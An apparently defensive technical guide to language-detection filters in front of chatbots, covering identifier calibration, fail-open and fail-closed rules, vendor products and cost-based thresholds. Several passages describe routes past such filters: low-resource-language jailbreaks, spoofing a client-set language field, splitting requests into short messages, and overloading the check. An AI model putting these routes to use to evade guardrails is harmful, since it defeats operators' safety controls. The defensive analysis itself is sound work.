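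Language identifiers differ more in how many languages they cover than in how accurate they are. LLM Guard's model recognises 20 languages, OpenLID-v3 recognises 194, and GlotLID has had more than 2,000 labels since 2024. An operator could instead ask a chatbot to name the language, but Meister and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT scored close to zero on more than half of 670 languages. Newer models may well do better.

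Speed is unlikely to decide which language identifier a filter uses. With 1,940 labels, fastText took 0.17 milliseconds per text and UniLID took 0.31. Transformers need more computation and memory, which matters when sorting billions of web pages. But a chatbot's user is already waiting for a large model to write an answer and would probably not notice the difference.

### When the right language is not a candidate

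All these systems are closed-set identifiers, which can answer only with languages they were trained on. Softmax hides this limitation. The probabilities must add up to 1, whatever the text, because each is a share of the same total:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{N} P(c \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}} = 1$$

The ratio between any two of them depends only on the difference between their scores:

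$$\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = e^{z_a - z_b}$$

Softmax therefore measures how much better one candidate fits than the others, not whether any of them fits well. If every score in the *bom dia* example fell by 10, all three languages would look like very poor matches, but the probabilities would not change.

If the developer had not included Portuguese, only Spanish and English would remain, with values of 20.1 and 0.4, so the probability of Spanish would be 20.1 / 20.5, or 0.98. The identifier would then label the Portuguese text as Spanish, with a higher probability than it gave the correct answer when Portuguese was included.

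LLM Guard's model has no label for Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, the four languages in which GPT-4 most often engaged with harmful requests in 2023. It therefore gives a Zulu prompt another language's label. An English-only filter still blocks the prompt if that label is Swahili, but lets it through if the label is English.

Kargaran and colleagues' results give an idea of how much closed-set tests overstate an identifier's accuracy. They tested CLD3, Google's identifier for about a hundred languages, on FLORES-200. When every text was in a language that both CLD3 and GlotLID supported, CLD3's F1 was 0.95. When the test included the other languages too, it fell to 0.75, while GlotLID's stayed at 0.98 because it supported nearly all of them. Discarding every CLD3 label with a confidence score below 0.7 reduced the false-positive rate only from 0.98% to 0.60%, which means that many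 of the wrong labels had scores of at least 0.7.

Sometimes the scores do reveal the problem. GlotLID's training data contained no Cherokee in the Cherokee script, and when given such text, the model spread its probability almost evenly over languages in several other scripts, including Chinese, Japanese and Thai. It often labelled the text Mandarin, but with a low score. A simple script check would also have caught this mistake.

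The same thing happens with text that isn't in any language. Fedorova and colleagues describe "trash bin" languages, labels that collect computer code, broken characters and text in unknown languages. In one large web collection, the trash bin was Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. OpenLID-v3 therefore has a "not-a-language" label, which could be useful in a chatbot whose users paste in code or error messages. The label helps less with text in an unknown human language, which may still resemble a known one.

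The identifier's candidate languages need to include those the operator wants to block, even if the operator doesn't support them. Removing unsupported languages would simplify the identifier, and UniLID lets developers do this without retraining, but an identifier left with only English would label every prompt English.

### What a confidence score of 0.9 means

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that about 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. Researchers check this by grouping labels by score and plotting the share that is correct in each group. GlotLID was almost perfectly calibrated on its own test set, except at some low scores, but the test set came from the same sources as its training data.

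The softmax formula does not guarantee the match. fastText averages its features, so a two-word message and a two-page letter with the same average get the same score, even though the letter contains far more evidence. UniLID has the opposite problem, because it multiplies probabilities as if the tokens were independent. If the customer writes *bom dia* twice, the 300-to-1 ratio in favour of Portuguese becomes 90,000 to 1, although the repetition adds no new evidence.

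Calibration also depends on the kind of text. The labels an identifier scores at 0.9 might be correct 90% of the time for news articles but only 70% of the time for chat messages. Meister and colleagues note that leaving out accents, which people often do when typing quickly in French or Vietnamese, reduces accuracy and calibration in many systems.

The same score can mean different things in different identifiers. CLD3 comes with preset thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, but Kargaran and colleagues used 0.3 and 0.5 for the fastText models because they gave too few labels at 0.7. Another tool, Franc, usually gives its first choice a score of 1.0 and several other languages scores close to 1.0, so its scores can't be probabilities.

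The word "calibrated" in a product's name isn't reliable evidence either that its scores match how often its predictions are correct. "Calibrated UniLID" is a version of UniLID with two corrections that reduce mistakes involving languages with little training data. The corrections raised the average F1 on held-out text from 0.916 to 0.949, but the developers say they didn't measure whether the scores match how often the predictions are correct.

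### Short and informal messages

The usual benchmarks contain few texts as short as the prompt "Where is my parcel?", which has 19 characters. Every text in WiLI, a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs, has more than 100 characters. Kargaran and colleagues removed the shortest 35% of UDHR sentences in each language before testing GlotLID. Even *CommonLID* (2026), which uses text from ordinary web pages, has an average line length of about 170 to 350 characters in most languages.

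Meister and colleagues did break down UniLID's accuracy by length, using 250,000 texts from the data they had set aside for testing.

| Length in characters | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 30 | 13,708 | 79.5% |
| 30–75 | 88,503 | 95.1% |
| 75–150 | 97,861 | 97.7% |
| 150–300 | 43,566 | 98.8% |
| Over 300 | 6,362 | 99.4% |

The overall accuracy was 96.0%, but only about one text in twenty had fewer than 30 characters. If half of a shop's messages were that short and the other half had 30 to 75 characters, the same accuracy rates for each length range would give an overall accuracy of about 87%.

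A short text has few features, so each one has a large effect. If the customer in the fastText example had written only *dia*, the average vector would be (1, 2), and the label would change to Spanish with a confidence score of 0.67.

The 79.5% figure comes from choosing among 1,940 labels, and choosing among fewer is easier. Hugging Face's *lid-neural-25.2* is an XLM-RoBERTa model that identifies 25 languages, in a version intended for short questions and search queries. Its developer reports 98.2% accuracy on such texts, against 97.3% for a comparable fastText model. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that training on short text and limiting the number of languages can recover much of the lost accuracy. However, a model limited in this way covers fewer of the world's languages.

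Accuracy depends on a text's style as well as its length. Meister and colleagues trained UniLID and fastText on WiLI and tested them on Tatoeba, a collection of short, informal sentences written by volunteers. UniLID's F1 fell from 0.96 on WiLI to 0.42 on Tatoeba, and fastText's fell from 0.95 to 0.16. Some of this fall is probably because Tatoeba has far more text in some languages than in others. A few sentences in a common language mislabelled as a rare one can outnumber the rare language's correct labels, and F1 averaged over languages gives both languages equal weight. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern in other informal text, where identifiers that did well on FLORES "degrade sharply".

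Identifiers that perform similarly on clean text can also perform very differently on social media. OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID did about equally well on general benchmarks. Fedorova and colleagues then tested them on the collected tweets of 123 users writing in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, three closely related languages. OpenLID-v3 applied the Croatian label to 2.6% of users who didn't write in Croatian, and GlotLID applied it to 26%. The two identifiers never gave the same user the same label.

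Ordinary typing errors seem to reduce accuracy less, at least in longer texts. When Meister and colleagues replaced 10% of the characters in WiLI paragraphs at random, both UniLID and fastText lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. At 25%, accuracy fell to 86% for UniLID and 89% for fastText. A paragraph still has plenty of intact character sequences after a few errors, but a four-word message may not.

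Some short messages don't contain enough information for any identifier. "No" is a word in English, Spanish and Italian, for example. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* criticises research for treating identification as a choice based on the text alone, and proposes making more use of context. Bayes' rule gives one way to do this:

$$P(\ell \mid s) \propto p(s \mid \ell)\,P(\ell)$$

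The last term is how likely the language is before reading the message, and UniLID sets it to the same value for every language. Suppose the only candidates are Spanish and English, and "no" is three times as likely in a Spanish message as in an English one. With equal starting probabilities, the message is 75% likely to be Spanish. If the starting probabilities instead reflect that 98% of the shop's customers write in English, the message is 94% likely to be English.

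Using this information would prevent many false blocks on honest customers' short replies. It would make little difference to a long prompt, whose text provides much stronger evidence. But it relies on the sender resembling the shop's usual customers, which an attacker could exploit by spreading a harmful request over several short Spanish messages.

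## How does a filter turn a detected language into a decision?

A language filter applies a short rule to the identifier's confidence scores. With an allow list, the rule looks like this in pseudocode:

```
scores   = identify(text)
detected = every language whose score reaches the threshold

if detected is empty:
    allow or block, as the operator chose for unclassified text
else if every language in detected is on the list:
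    allow
else:
    block
```

An operator who only wants to record unlisted languages would replace "block" with "flag". Real products differ most in how they treat unclassified text and how much text they label at once.

### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose an English-only filter has a threshold of 0.6. The identifier scores a message 0.45 for Swahili, 0.35 for English, and a total of 0.20 for other languages. No language reaches 0.6, so the message is unclassified.

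Two filters with the same language identifier, list of allowed languages and confidence threshold can treat this message differently. A filter that fails open allows it, because it blocks only text confidently identified as an unlisted language, while one that fails closed blocks it, because it allows only text confidently identified as a listed language.

If the threshold $t$ is above 0.5 and the scores add up to 1, at most one language can reach it. With $p_c$ as the score of language $c$ and $A$ as the list of allowed languages, the two filters then block a text when

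$$\text{fail open:}\quad \max_{c \notin A} p_c \ge t$$

$$\text{fail closed:}\quad \max_{c \in A} p_c < t$$

In the example, the highest score outside the list is 0.45, so the first condition is false. The highest score on the list is 0.35, so the second is true.

Raising the threshold has opposite effects in the two filters. A fail-open filter blocks fewer messages, because an unlisted language needs a higher score to trigger a block, while a fail-closed filter blocks more, because English needs a higher score to pass. For example, a fail-closed filter passes a message that scores 0.55 for English and 0.25 for Swahili at a threshold of 0.5, but blocks it at 0.6.

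A fail-closed filter can also block a text that is almost certainly in a supported language. In the earlier *bom dia* example, Portuguese scored 0.73 and Spanish 0.27. A shop that supports both languages and sets a threshold of 0.8 would block the greeting because neither score reaches the threshold, even though they add up to more than 0.99. Adding the scores of all supported languages and comparing the total with the threshold would fix this, but none of the products described here has a documented option to do so.

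### How three products treat unclassified text

LLM Guard's Language Scanner fails open. Protect AI documents that when no language scores above the threshold, the scanner marks the prompt as valid and gives it a risk score of 0. The score is misleading because a system that combines several scanners' results would receive the same 0 for text whose language the scanner couldn't identify as for text with no risk.

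The page doesn't give the scanner's default threshold. Visitors to Protect AI's demonstration app on Hugging Face can set the thresholds for toxicity and prompt injection, which both start at 0.75, but not for language. Operators should therefore set the value themselves or check it in their installed version.

Protect AI's page also gives 22 as the number of supported languages, but it lists only the 20 that the model recognises, and Korean is not one of them. A shop with Korean customers could add Korean to its allow list, but the identifier would never produce that label. Messages in Korean would pass only if the identifier left them unclassified or labelled them as another allowed language.

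CrowdStrike lets the operator choose through a setting called "Ignore unclassified languages". The setting covers unknown languages and text too short to classify, and it applies to the "Block all except" and "Report all except" rules. An English-only rule would block the Swahili and English message in the example only if the setting were off.

F5's *Language Identification* describes a component of the company's AI Gateway, which sits between an application and its models. If the best label scores below the default threshold of 0.5, the software returns "unknown" with a confidence of 0.0. When the operator turns rejection on, every detected language must be on the allow list, but F5 doesn't make clear whether "unknown" counts as a detected language. An operator can find out by sending the filter some ambiguous text. Because the software replaces the original label and score, a reviewer can't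 tell from the log whether the text was nearly identified as English or as Swahili.

Failing open can let prompts through in the languages the identifier handles worst. LLM Guard's model has no label for Zulu, and if it spreads its scores over several languages when given a Zulu prompt, the prompt passes. An operator who installed the filter because the protected model is less safe in low-resource languages would then admit some of the prompts the filter was meant to stop. Failing closed would block the Zulu prompt, but it would also block some short replies from honest customers. F5 reports that its identifier is about 76% accurate on texts of one to five tokens, 96% on six to ten, and 99% on longer ones.

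The same choice arises when a check can't run. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has a plug-in that sends prompts to Lakera Guard, a commercial safety service. By default, the plug-in lets through any request it can't inspect, but the operator can change this with the "fail_mode" setting. An operator who chose to block unclassified text should also decide what happens if the identifier crashes or takes too long, because an attacker could otherwise get a prompt through when the filter is overloaded.

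These differences matter to anyone who changes products, as many users of LLM Guard will probably have to. *LLM Guard Is Archived*, by Ben at Grepture, which sells a competing product, reports that the project's code repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a review of the toolkit, says that Protect AI has also stopped maintaining its models on Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *Pangea AI Guard integration* tells users of that service, which has allow and ban lists for 100 languages, to move to CrowdStrike's software. A company that moved from LLM Guard to CrowdStrike with the same English-only list could start blocking unclassified messages that used to pass, unless it turned on the setting that ignores them.

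### Whole texts, sentences and fragments

The filter also needs a rule for how much text to label at a time. Suppose a customer writes 40 words in English, then a 10-word sentence in Russian. If the identifier labels the message as a whole, English will probably have the highest score, and an English-only filter may let the Russian sentence through. If the identifier labels each sentence separately, the filter can block the message because of its last sentence.

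LLM Guard offers both options. Protect AI's *Changelog* shows that the developers added sentence matching in version 0.3.7 "for better accuracy (will become slower)". The greater accuracy applies to mixed texts, where one label can't describe the whole message. Each sentence contains less evidence than the full text, though, and each one is another chance for a mistake. Suppose the identifier wrongly gives an unlisted language a high score in 1% of English sentences, and one such sentence is enough to block a message. If the mistakes are independent, a message of $n$ English sentences is wrongly blocked with probability

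$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

For ten sentences, this is about 9.6%.

Labelling the whole text has a different problem when the text is long, because a transformer can process only a limited number of tokens at once. An earlier entry in Protect AI's changelog describes a fix that cuts long prompts to the model's maximum length. If the Language Scanner does this when it checks a prompt as a whole, the language of anything after the cut does not affect the decision.

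F5 avoids the limit by dividing the text into chunks of 128 tokens by default, which the operator can change to between 32 and 512. The customer's 50-word message would probably fit in one chunk, so F5's filter would treat it much as a whole-text filter would. In a long prompt, a page of Russian at the end would get its own label. A short Russian passage split between two chunks might not, because each chunk would contain only part of it.

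F5's *Prompt Guard* reduces this problem by making neighbouring chunks overlap by half. It is an experimental classifier for prompt injection, an attack that uses text in a prompt to override the operator's instructions. The overlap requires more computation because the software processes much of the text twice. F5 describes no overlap for its language identifier.

CrowdStrike's software reports the languages of fragments within a text, and the operator decides how large a fragment must be to count. A language is "primary" if it exceeds either a minimum number of words or a minimum share of the text. Otherwise it is "secondary", and the operator can choose to have every secondary language reported, regardless of what is on the lists. CrowdStrike's description implies that the block rule applies only to primary languages.

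The Russian sentence in the customer's message has ten words and makes up 20% of the text. It would be secondary under a minimum of 15 words and a minimum share of 30%, both invented for this example. Lowering the word minimum to eight would make it primary, and an English-only rule would then block the message.

The filter blocks a text that exceeds either minimum, so the word count tends to matter in long texts and the share in short ones. A 20-word Russian quotation makes up 2% of a 1,000-word English document, but it exceeds the 15-word minimum, so the filter would block the whole document. Two Russian words are enough to block a four-word message because they make up half the text. An operator whose users paste in long documents might therefore need a much higher word minimum than one whose users send short questions.

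In CrowdStrike's sample report, English has a confidence score of 1 as the primary language and Russian has 0.99 as a secondary one. The scores add up to 1.99, so they can't be shares of a single total like the softmax scores described earlier. The software evidently scores the fragments separately, so two languages in the same prompt can both pass even a high threshold.

### When the application states the language

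Model Armor, Google's service for checking prompts and answers, lets an application state the language of the user's prompt in an optional field. According to Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata*, Model Armor then skips automatic detection and relies only on the stated language. If the field is empty and the operator has enabled multi-language detection, the service detects the language automatically and uses the result when it checks the text.

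Stating the language of a message, rather than detecting it, can be useful when an operator's server has just translated the message into English, because the language is already known and detection could get it wrong. Stating the language could also help with short messages, which identifiers often mislabel.

The field becomes a weakness if an untrusted client, such as an app on the user's device, can set it. An attacker could then label a prompt in another language as English, and Model Armor would have no detected language to compare with the label. Checks suited to English might miss harmful content in the prompt. This is an inference from Google's description of the field, not a reported attack. To prevent it, the operator's server can discard any value the client sends and either set the field itself or leave it empty.

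The same reasoning applies to a filter that takes the language from a browser setting or a menu, because an attacker can change either.

### Translating instead of blocking

Some products translate text in the wrong language. Guardrails AI's *Correct Language* checks the model's answer, so it acts after any jailbreak has reached the model. The operator names the expected language. In the documented example, which expects English and uses a threshold of 0.75, "Thank you" passes and "Danke" fails. The software then tries to translate the failed text into the expected language with a version of Meta's translation model NLLB-200.

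Translating a German answer into English helps an honest customer who asked in English. It offers little protection by itself, because translation does not make a harmful answer safe. A safety classifier placed after the translation might detect the harm more easily, if the translation preserved it.

Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, can translate the prompt before the model receives it. In one example from its documentation, the target language is English, the threshold is 0.8, and a separate language model detects the prompt's language. Translation can help against jailbreaks that rely on the model's weaker safety training in another language, because the model receives the request in English. The defence then depends on the quality of the translation and on how well the model refuses in English.

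### Making the decision take effect

A filter may only report its decision and leave the operator's application to enforce it. LLM Guard's scanner returns the text, a true or false value for whether the prompt is valid, and a risk score. The application has to check whether the prompt was marked valid and stop the request if it wasn't. In Cankurt's example, the application raises an error if any scanner returns false. If a developer left out that check, the scanner would still run, but the prompt would still reach the model.

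F5's filter blocks nothing by default. Rejection is off and the list of allowed languages is empty, which allows every language, so the software only adds a language tag to the request. Similarly, Guardrails AI's default response to a failed check is "noop" (no operation), so an operator who wants the translated text should choose another response.

With CrowdStrike's software, enforcement also depends on where the rule runs. Rules for text entered in a browser can block it, as can rules in a gateway or inside an application. Other rules on a user's computer only report, even if the operator selected "Block". Software that collects logs can't block either, because it processes them separately from the live request. Before relying on any of these filters, an operator should send a harmless message in an unlisted language and confirm that it never reaches the model.

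F5 recommends running language identification before the other checks, which makes sense because those checks may work in only a few languages. Its Prompt Guard covers eight, and F5 warns that it won't detect attacks in any other. An operator could put those eight languages on the language filter's list so that Prompt Guard receives mostly text it can assess.

A prompt that fails the language check may still go through the other checks. According to Protect AI's *API*, LLM Guard's server runs its scanners in the order the operator lists them and, by default, continues after one fails. The operator can make it stop at the first failure with the "SCAN_FAIL_FAST" setting, which doesn't control whether the filter fails open or closed. Continuing takes more computation but can show whether the blocked prompts were also attacks.

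### How long the check takes

Protect AI timed the Language Scanner on an input of length 1,362, probably measured in characters. The scan took an average of 243 milliseconds on an ordinary Amazon server and 271 on a server with a graphics processor (GPU), which normally runs neural networks faster. Running the model on the GPU in ONNX, a format designed for efficient use of trained models, cut the average to 8 milliseconds.

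These averages exaggerate the difference because each comes from only five runs. If Protect AI calculated its percentiles by interpolating between runs, as is usual, the published figures are enough to work out the time of the slowest run and the average of the other four.

| Setup | Published average (ms) | Slowest run (ms) | Average of other four (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon server without a GPU | 243 | 1,094 | 31 |
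| Amazon server with a GPU | 271 | 1,231 | 31 |
| Same GPU server, with ONNX | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| Azure server without a GPU | 339 | 473 | 306 |

On the first two servers, one run took more than a second and the others took about 31 milliseconds. The slow run was probably the first, when software often has to load or prepare the model. In the other runs, ONNX made the GPU check about five times as fast, a useful gain but much smaller than the averages suggest. The Azure server was slow in every run, and ONNX reduced its average only to 285 milliseconds. An operator therefore needs to time the filter on its own hardware, with the model already loaded.

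The benchmark also has a "QPS" column, which measures how much text the scanner processes per second, although the abbreviation usually means queries per second. The first server's value of 5,595 equals the input length divided by the average time. At 243 milliseconds per check, that server could handle only about four prompts a second if it processed them one at a time.

A filter that checks only the script of the text can be much faster. OxideShield, another security product, has one that its developer claims takes less than 5 milliseconds and uses 50 kilobytes of memory, whereas F5's identifier needs 1.12 gigabytes. An operator could run the script filter first to block prompts in scripts that no supported language uses, then run the slower identifier on the rest.

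## How should the language list and the threshold be chosen?

A language belongs on the list if customers need it, the model has passed refusal tests in it, and the safety classifier covers it. Let $N$ be the languages customers need, $R$ those in which the operator has tested the model's refusals, and $C$ those the classifier covers. The supported-language list is then

$$A = N \cap R \cap C$$

The right threshold depends on which mistake costs the operator more: a false block, or a prompt that gets through in an unsupported language.

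### Three sets of languages

Suppose a South African shop protects its assistant with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's set of safety checks. In this table, the classifier column is based on AWS's published coverage for attacks in prompts, and the two columns before it are invented.

| Language | Customers need it | Refusals tested | Classifier covers it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | yes | yes | allow |
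| Afrikaans | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| Portuguese | yes | no | yes | test refusals first |
| Zulu | yes | yes | no | handle separately |
| German | no | yes | yes | leave off |

German meets both security conditions, but no customer needs it. If the shop leaves German off the list, it won't have to retest the language whenever the model changes, and attackers will have one fewer language to try. In the 2023 tests, attacks on GPT-4 succeeded more often when attackers could choose from more languages.

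The list also has to use the identifier's own language codes. Kargaran and colleagues point out that fastText's ready-made 176-language identifier uses "als" for Alemannic German, while the international standard gives that code to Tosk Albanian. An operator who entered the standard code to allow Albanian would allow Alemannic German instead.

### What Amazon and Microsoft cover

AWS calls its guardrails "ineffective" in unsupported languages, and the supported languages depend on the product tier and the type of check. The Classic tier covers English, French and Spanish. In mid-2026, the Standard tier listed 84 language entries for prompt attacks and 100 for denied topics (subjects the operator tells the chatbot to avoid), though some entries are the same language in a second script.

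The 16 entries listed only for denied topics include Zulu, Xhosa, Hausa, Scottish Gaelic and Hindi in Latin letters. An operator who copied the longer list would allow these languages even though AWS does not claim that the classifier can detect jailbreaks in them. Zulu and Scottish Gaelic were also among GPT-4's four weakest languages in 2023. The other two, Hmong and Guarani, are on neither list.

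The prompt-attack list includes Hindi but not romanised Hindi. An operator should therefore allow Hindi only in Devanagari, its usual script, if the identifier can distinguish the two. GlotLID, for example, has separate labels for different scripts of the same language.

A classifier can miss harmful texts even in the languages it covers. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) reports that the Standard tier had a recall of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88% in the 14 most common languages. The classifier may miss up to 22% of harmful texts. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that pass, which suggests that about 98% of harmless texts passed. AWS ran these tests itself, and the results could be worse in languages outside the 14.

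Microsoft's equivalent classifier covers far fewer languages. According to *Prompt Shields*, Microsoft trained and tested it on Chinese, English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Japanese and Portuguese, and other languages "might work but with varying quality".

AWS's list has 84 entries and Microsoft's has eight, but these totals exaggerate the difference because the companies count differently. AWS includes languages in which it tested the classifier without tuning it. It has both tuned and tested the prompt-attack check in only 17 languages, which include all eight of Microsoft's. An operator could reasonably start with those 17 and add others after running its own tests, which AWS strongly recommends.

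Operators can easily use the language list for the wrong tier. AWS introduced the Standard tier in June 2025 but left existing guardrails on the Classic tier by default. An operator with an older guardrail could copy the current Standard list and allow dozens of languages that the guardrail's classifier doesn't cover.

Switching tiers could also be a problem for an operator that has to keep its data in one country. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* tells operators to turn on cross-Region inference, which can process text in another AWS region.

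### When customers need a language the classifier lacks

The shop's Zulu-speaking customers still need help. Adding Zulu to the allow list would send their messages to a classifier that may not recognise an attack, while blocking Zulu would turn all of these customers away. The shop has several options between the two.

It could translate Zulu messages into English before classifying them. As described earlier, this detected toxic text better than a multilingual classifier did in most low-resource languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three services on a related task, identifying what users wanted an assistant to do, such as set an alarm. The services choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. In one test, native speakers had written 640 requests in each of Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Machine translation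 into English raised accuracy from 84% to 89% on OpenAI's service, from 81% to 91% on Perplexity's and from 70% to 92% on Microsoft's.

After translation, a request to set an alarm is easier to recognise than a disguised attack, so the shop would still need to test the whole process with harmful requests in Zulu. It should also decide whether the model receives the Zulu original or the English translation, because refusal tests on the original don't apply to the translation.

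AWS's denied-topics check can add some protection, since it covers Zulu. The shop could define questions about weapons as a denied topic, for example, but the check wouldn't stop a jailbreak on a subject the shop hadn't banned.

A limited service would be enough for many customers. The shop could answer common Zulu questions about orders with replies its staff had written in advance, and pass the rest to a Zulu-speaking employee. This avoids the jailbreak risk because the model never writes an answer.

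An attack has to get past both the classifier and the model, so a provider with a very safe model might reasonably allow Zulu without classifier coverage. If the classifier misses 22% of harmful requests in English and the model answers 5% of the ones it misses, attacks succeed about 1.1% of the time. For Zulu to be as safe without a working classifier, the model would have to answer no more than 1.1% of harmful Zulu requests.

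Showing this requires a fairly large test. If an operator sees no harmful answers in $n$ independent tests, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. The shop would need to test roughly 270 harmful requests in Zulu and see no harmful answers. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Once the language list is chosen, the filter needs a rule for prompts whose language is uncertain. Let $q$ be the probability that the prompt is in an unsupported language, $F$ the harm from a false block, and $M$ the harm from passing a prompt in an unsupported language.

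If the filter blocks the prompt, it makes a mistake only if the language is supported, which has probability $1-q$. If it passes the prompt, it makes a mistake only if the language is unsupported. The expected costs are therefore

$$\text{block: } F(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{pass: } Mq$$

Blocking is cheaper when $Mq > F(1-q)$, which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The filter should block when $q$ is above 0.2 if a wrong pass is four times as bad as a false block ($F=1$, $M=4$), and only when $q$ is above 0.8 if the ratio is reversed ($F=4$, $M=1$).

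The first setting would block a prompt that is 75% likely to be in a supported language. Choosing the less probable class can be better when some mistakes are worse than others, according to lecture slides from LMU Munich. The slides cite Elkan's 2001 paper on such decisions, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

The formula is easy to confuse with the ratio $F/M$, which is the threshold for the odds, $q/(1-q)$, rather than the probability. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, gives a threshold of 1/5 for mistakes weighted 1 and 5, whereas the formula gives 1/6.

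Operators may also overestimate $M$ by using the cost of a successful jailbreak. Most prompts in unsupported languages are harmless, and many attacks fail. If $a$ is the share of these prompts that are attacks, $s$ the share of attacks that succeed and $H$ the harm from one success, then

$$M = a \times s \times H$$

Suppose that one in 200 prompts in unsupported languages is an attack, 8% of these attacks succeed, and a successful attack does 10,000 times as much harm as a false block. Then $M = 0.005 \times 0.08 \times 10{,}000 = 4$. If blocked attackers try again in English and succeed 0.5% of the time, the filter lowers their success rate by only 7.5 percentage points, and $M$ falls to 3.75.

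The formula also assumes that correctly blocking an unsupported language costs nothing. In practice, most of the people affected have harmless questions, and the shop may lose them as customers. If each such block costs $K$ on average, the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M-K}$$

With $F=1$, $M=4$ and $K=1$, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If $K$ is as large as $M$, blocking never reduces the expected loss, whatever the identifier's confidence. The operator should then flag or route these prompts instead.

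### Adding up the supported languages

To use the cost rule, the filter needs the total probability of all unsupported languages. If the identifier's scores add up to 1, it can get this by subtracting the scores of the supported languages:

$$q = 1 - \sum_{c \in A} p_c$$

Suppose a shop supports both Danish and Norwegian, and the identifier scores a message 0.47 for Danish, 0.48 for Norwegian and 0.05 for everything else. A filter that requires one supported language to reach 0.6 would block the message, as with *bom dia* earlier. But the two languages together score 0.95, so $q$ is only 0.05 and the message passes under either of the thresholds for $q$ given above.

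Adding the scores also helps with unsupported languages. Suppose a message scores 0.3 each for Zulu, Xhosa and Swahili and 0.1 for English. An English-only filter that fails open when no language reaches 0.6 would let it through. The scores for the unlisted languages add up to 0.9, so a filter that uses their total would block the message at a threshold of either 0.2 or 0.8.

GlotLID's developers use the same kind of addition for groups of related varieties. For example, they calculate the probability of Akan, a language of Ghana, by adding the scores of its varieties, such as Twi. Adding scores matters most for varieties that the identifier often confuses. In one test, GlotLID labelled 829 of 1,012 Najdi Arabic sentences as Standard Arabic. This error doesn't affect a shop that supports both, as long as both labels are on the list.

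The cost rule gives a maximum for the unsupported total, $F/(F+M)$. If a product's filter instead takes a minimum score for supported languages, the operator has to enter $1 - F/(F+M)$. With $F=1$ and $M=4$, the maximum is 0.2 and the minimum is 0.8. Entering 0.2 as the minimum would make the filter act as if false blocks were the worse mistake.

The calculation also needs all the scores, but some products return only the best label or a final decision, so the operator may have to run the identifier separately. The calculation doesn't work for products whose scores don't add up to 1.

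### Tuning on real traffic

The cost rule gives the right threshold only if the scores are calibrated for the messages that the operator receives. Message length strongly affects these scores. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average score of 0.98 for full sentences but only 0.31 for single words. If a shop required the scores for its supported languages to add up to at least 0.8, almost all full sentences in those languages would pass, but many one-word replies would not.

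Some single words will inevitably score low, but training causes part of the problem. When Radoła and colleagues trained a similar identifier on single words as well as sentences, the average score for words rose to 0.50, and the average for sentences was still 0.96. An operator who receives many short messages might gain more from changing the identifier than from adjusting the threshold.

The best threshold can also vary by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes how the developers of a large multilingual text collection trained models on web pages selected at different thresholds. Arabic and Russian worked best with thresholds above 0.8, while Swahili worked best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of its pages. The developers then set each language's threshold one standard deviation below the median score, within limits of 0.3 and 0.9:

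$$t = \max\{0.3,\ \min\{0.9,\ \text{median} - \sigma\}\}$$

If a language's scores have a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives a threshold of 0.80. Operators shouldn't copy this formula for a security filter, because it is meant for selecting good training text and doesn't account for the harm an attack could cause. The results show that the same score can be unusually low in one language and normal in another.

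A small change in the threshold can remove a lot of text. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages, raising the minimum GlotLID score from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced the German text from 41.8 billion tokens to 26.1 billion. The higher threshold removed a disproportionate amount of text from long documents, so a long text doesn't guarantee a high score.

An operator can find a suitable threshold by running the filter in flag-only mode for a few weeks. People who know the languages then label a sample of the messages, and the operator groups the sample by language and length. For each group, the operator counts the mistakes each threshold would have caused and weights them by the harm they do.

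The table shows invented results for 1,000 messages of under 30 characters.

| Block when $q$ exceeds | False blocks | Wrong passes | Cost if $F=1$, $M=4$ | Cost if $F=4$, $M=1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 90 | 4 | 106 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 70 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 20 | 88 | 52 |

With $F=1$ and $M=4$, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2, but 0.5 gives a lower total loss in this sample because the identifier is poorly calibrated. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 lets through 66 more messages. The identifier gave each of them a 20% to 50% probability of being in an unsupported language, but only six (9%) were. The operator could use 0.5 for short messages and repeat the calculation for longer ones, where 0.2 might work well.

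The test set should have the same mix of languages as the real traffic, or the operator should adjust the counts to match. Suppose the filter catches every prompt in an unsupported language and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. If half the test prompts were in unsupported languages, about 1% of all blocks would be false. If only 1% of real prompts are in unsupported languages, about half the blocks would be false.

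The operator should then check the threshold on messages it didn't use to choose it. Yao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for an error rate of 5% among the requests the service handled automatically. They chose the thresholds using 500 requests and tested them on another 500. The error rate exceeded 5% in about half of the tests.

A stricter statistical test needed at least 300 labelled examples per language to confirm the target more than half the time, and even then did so on only two of the three services. A shop with 40 labelled messages in Xhosa therefore has too few to set a reliable threshold for Xhosa alone, but it could combine them with messages of similar length in other languages.

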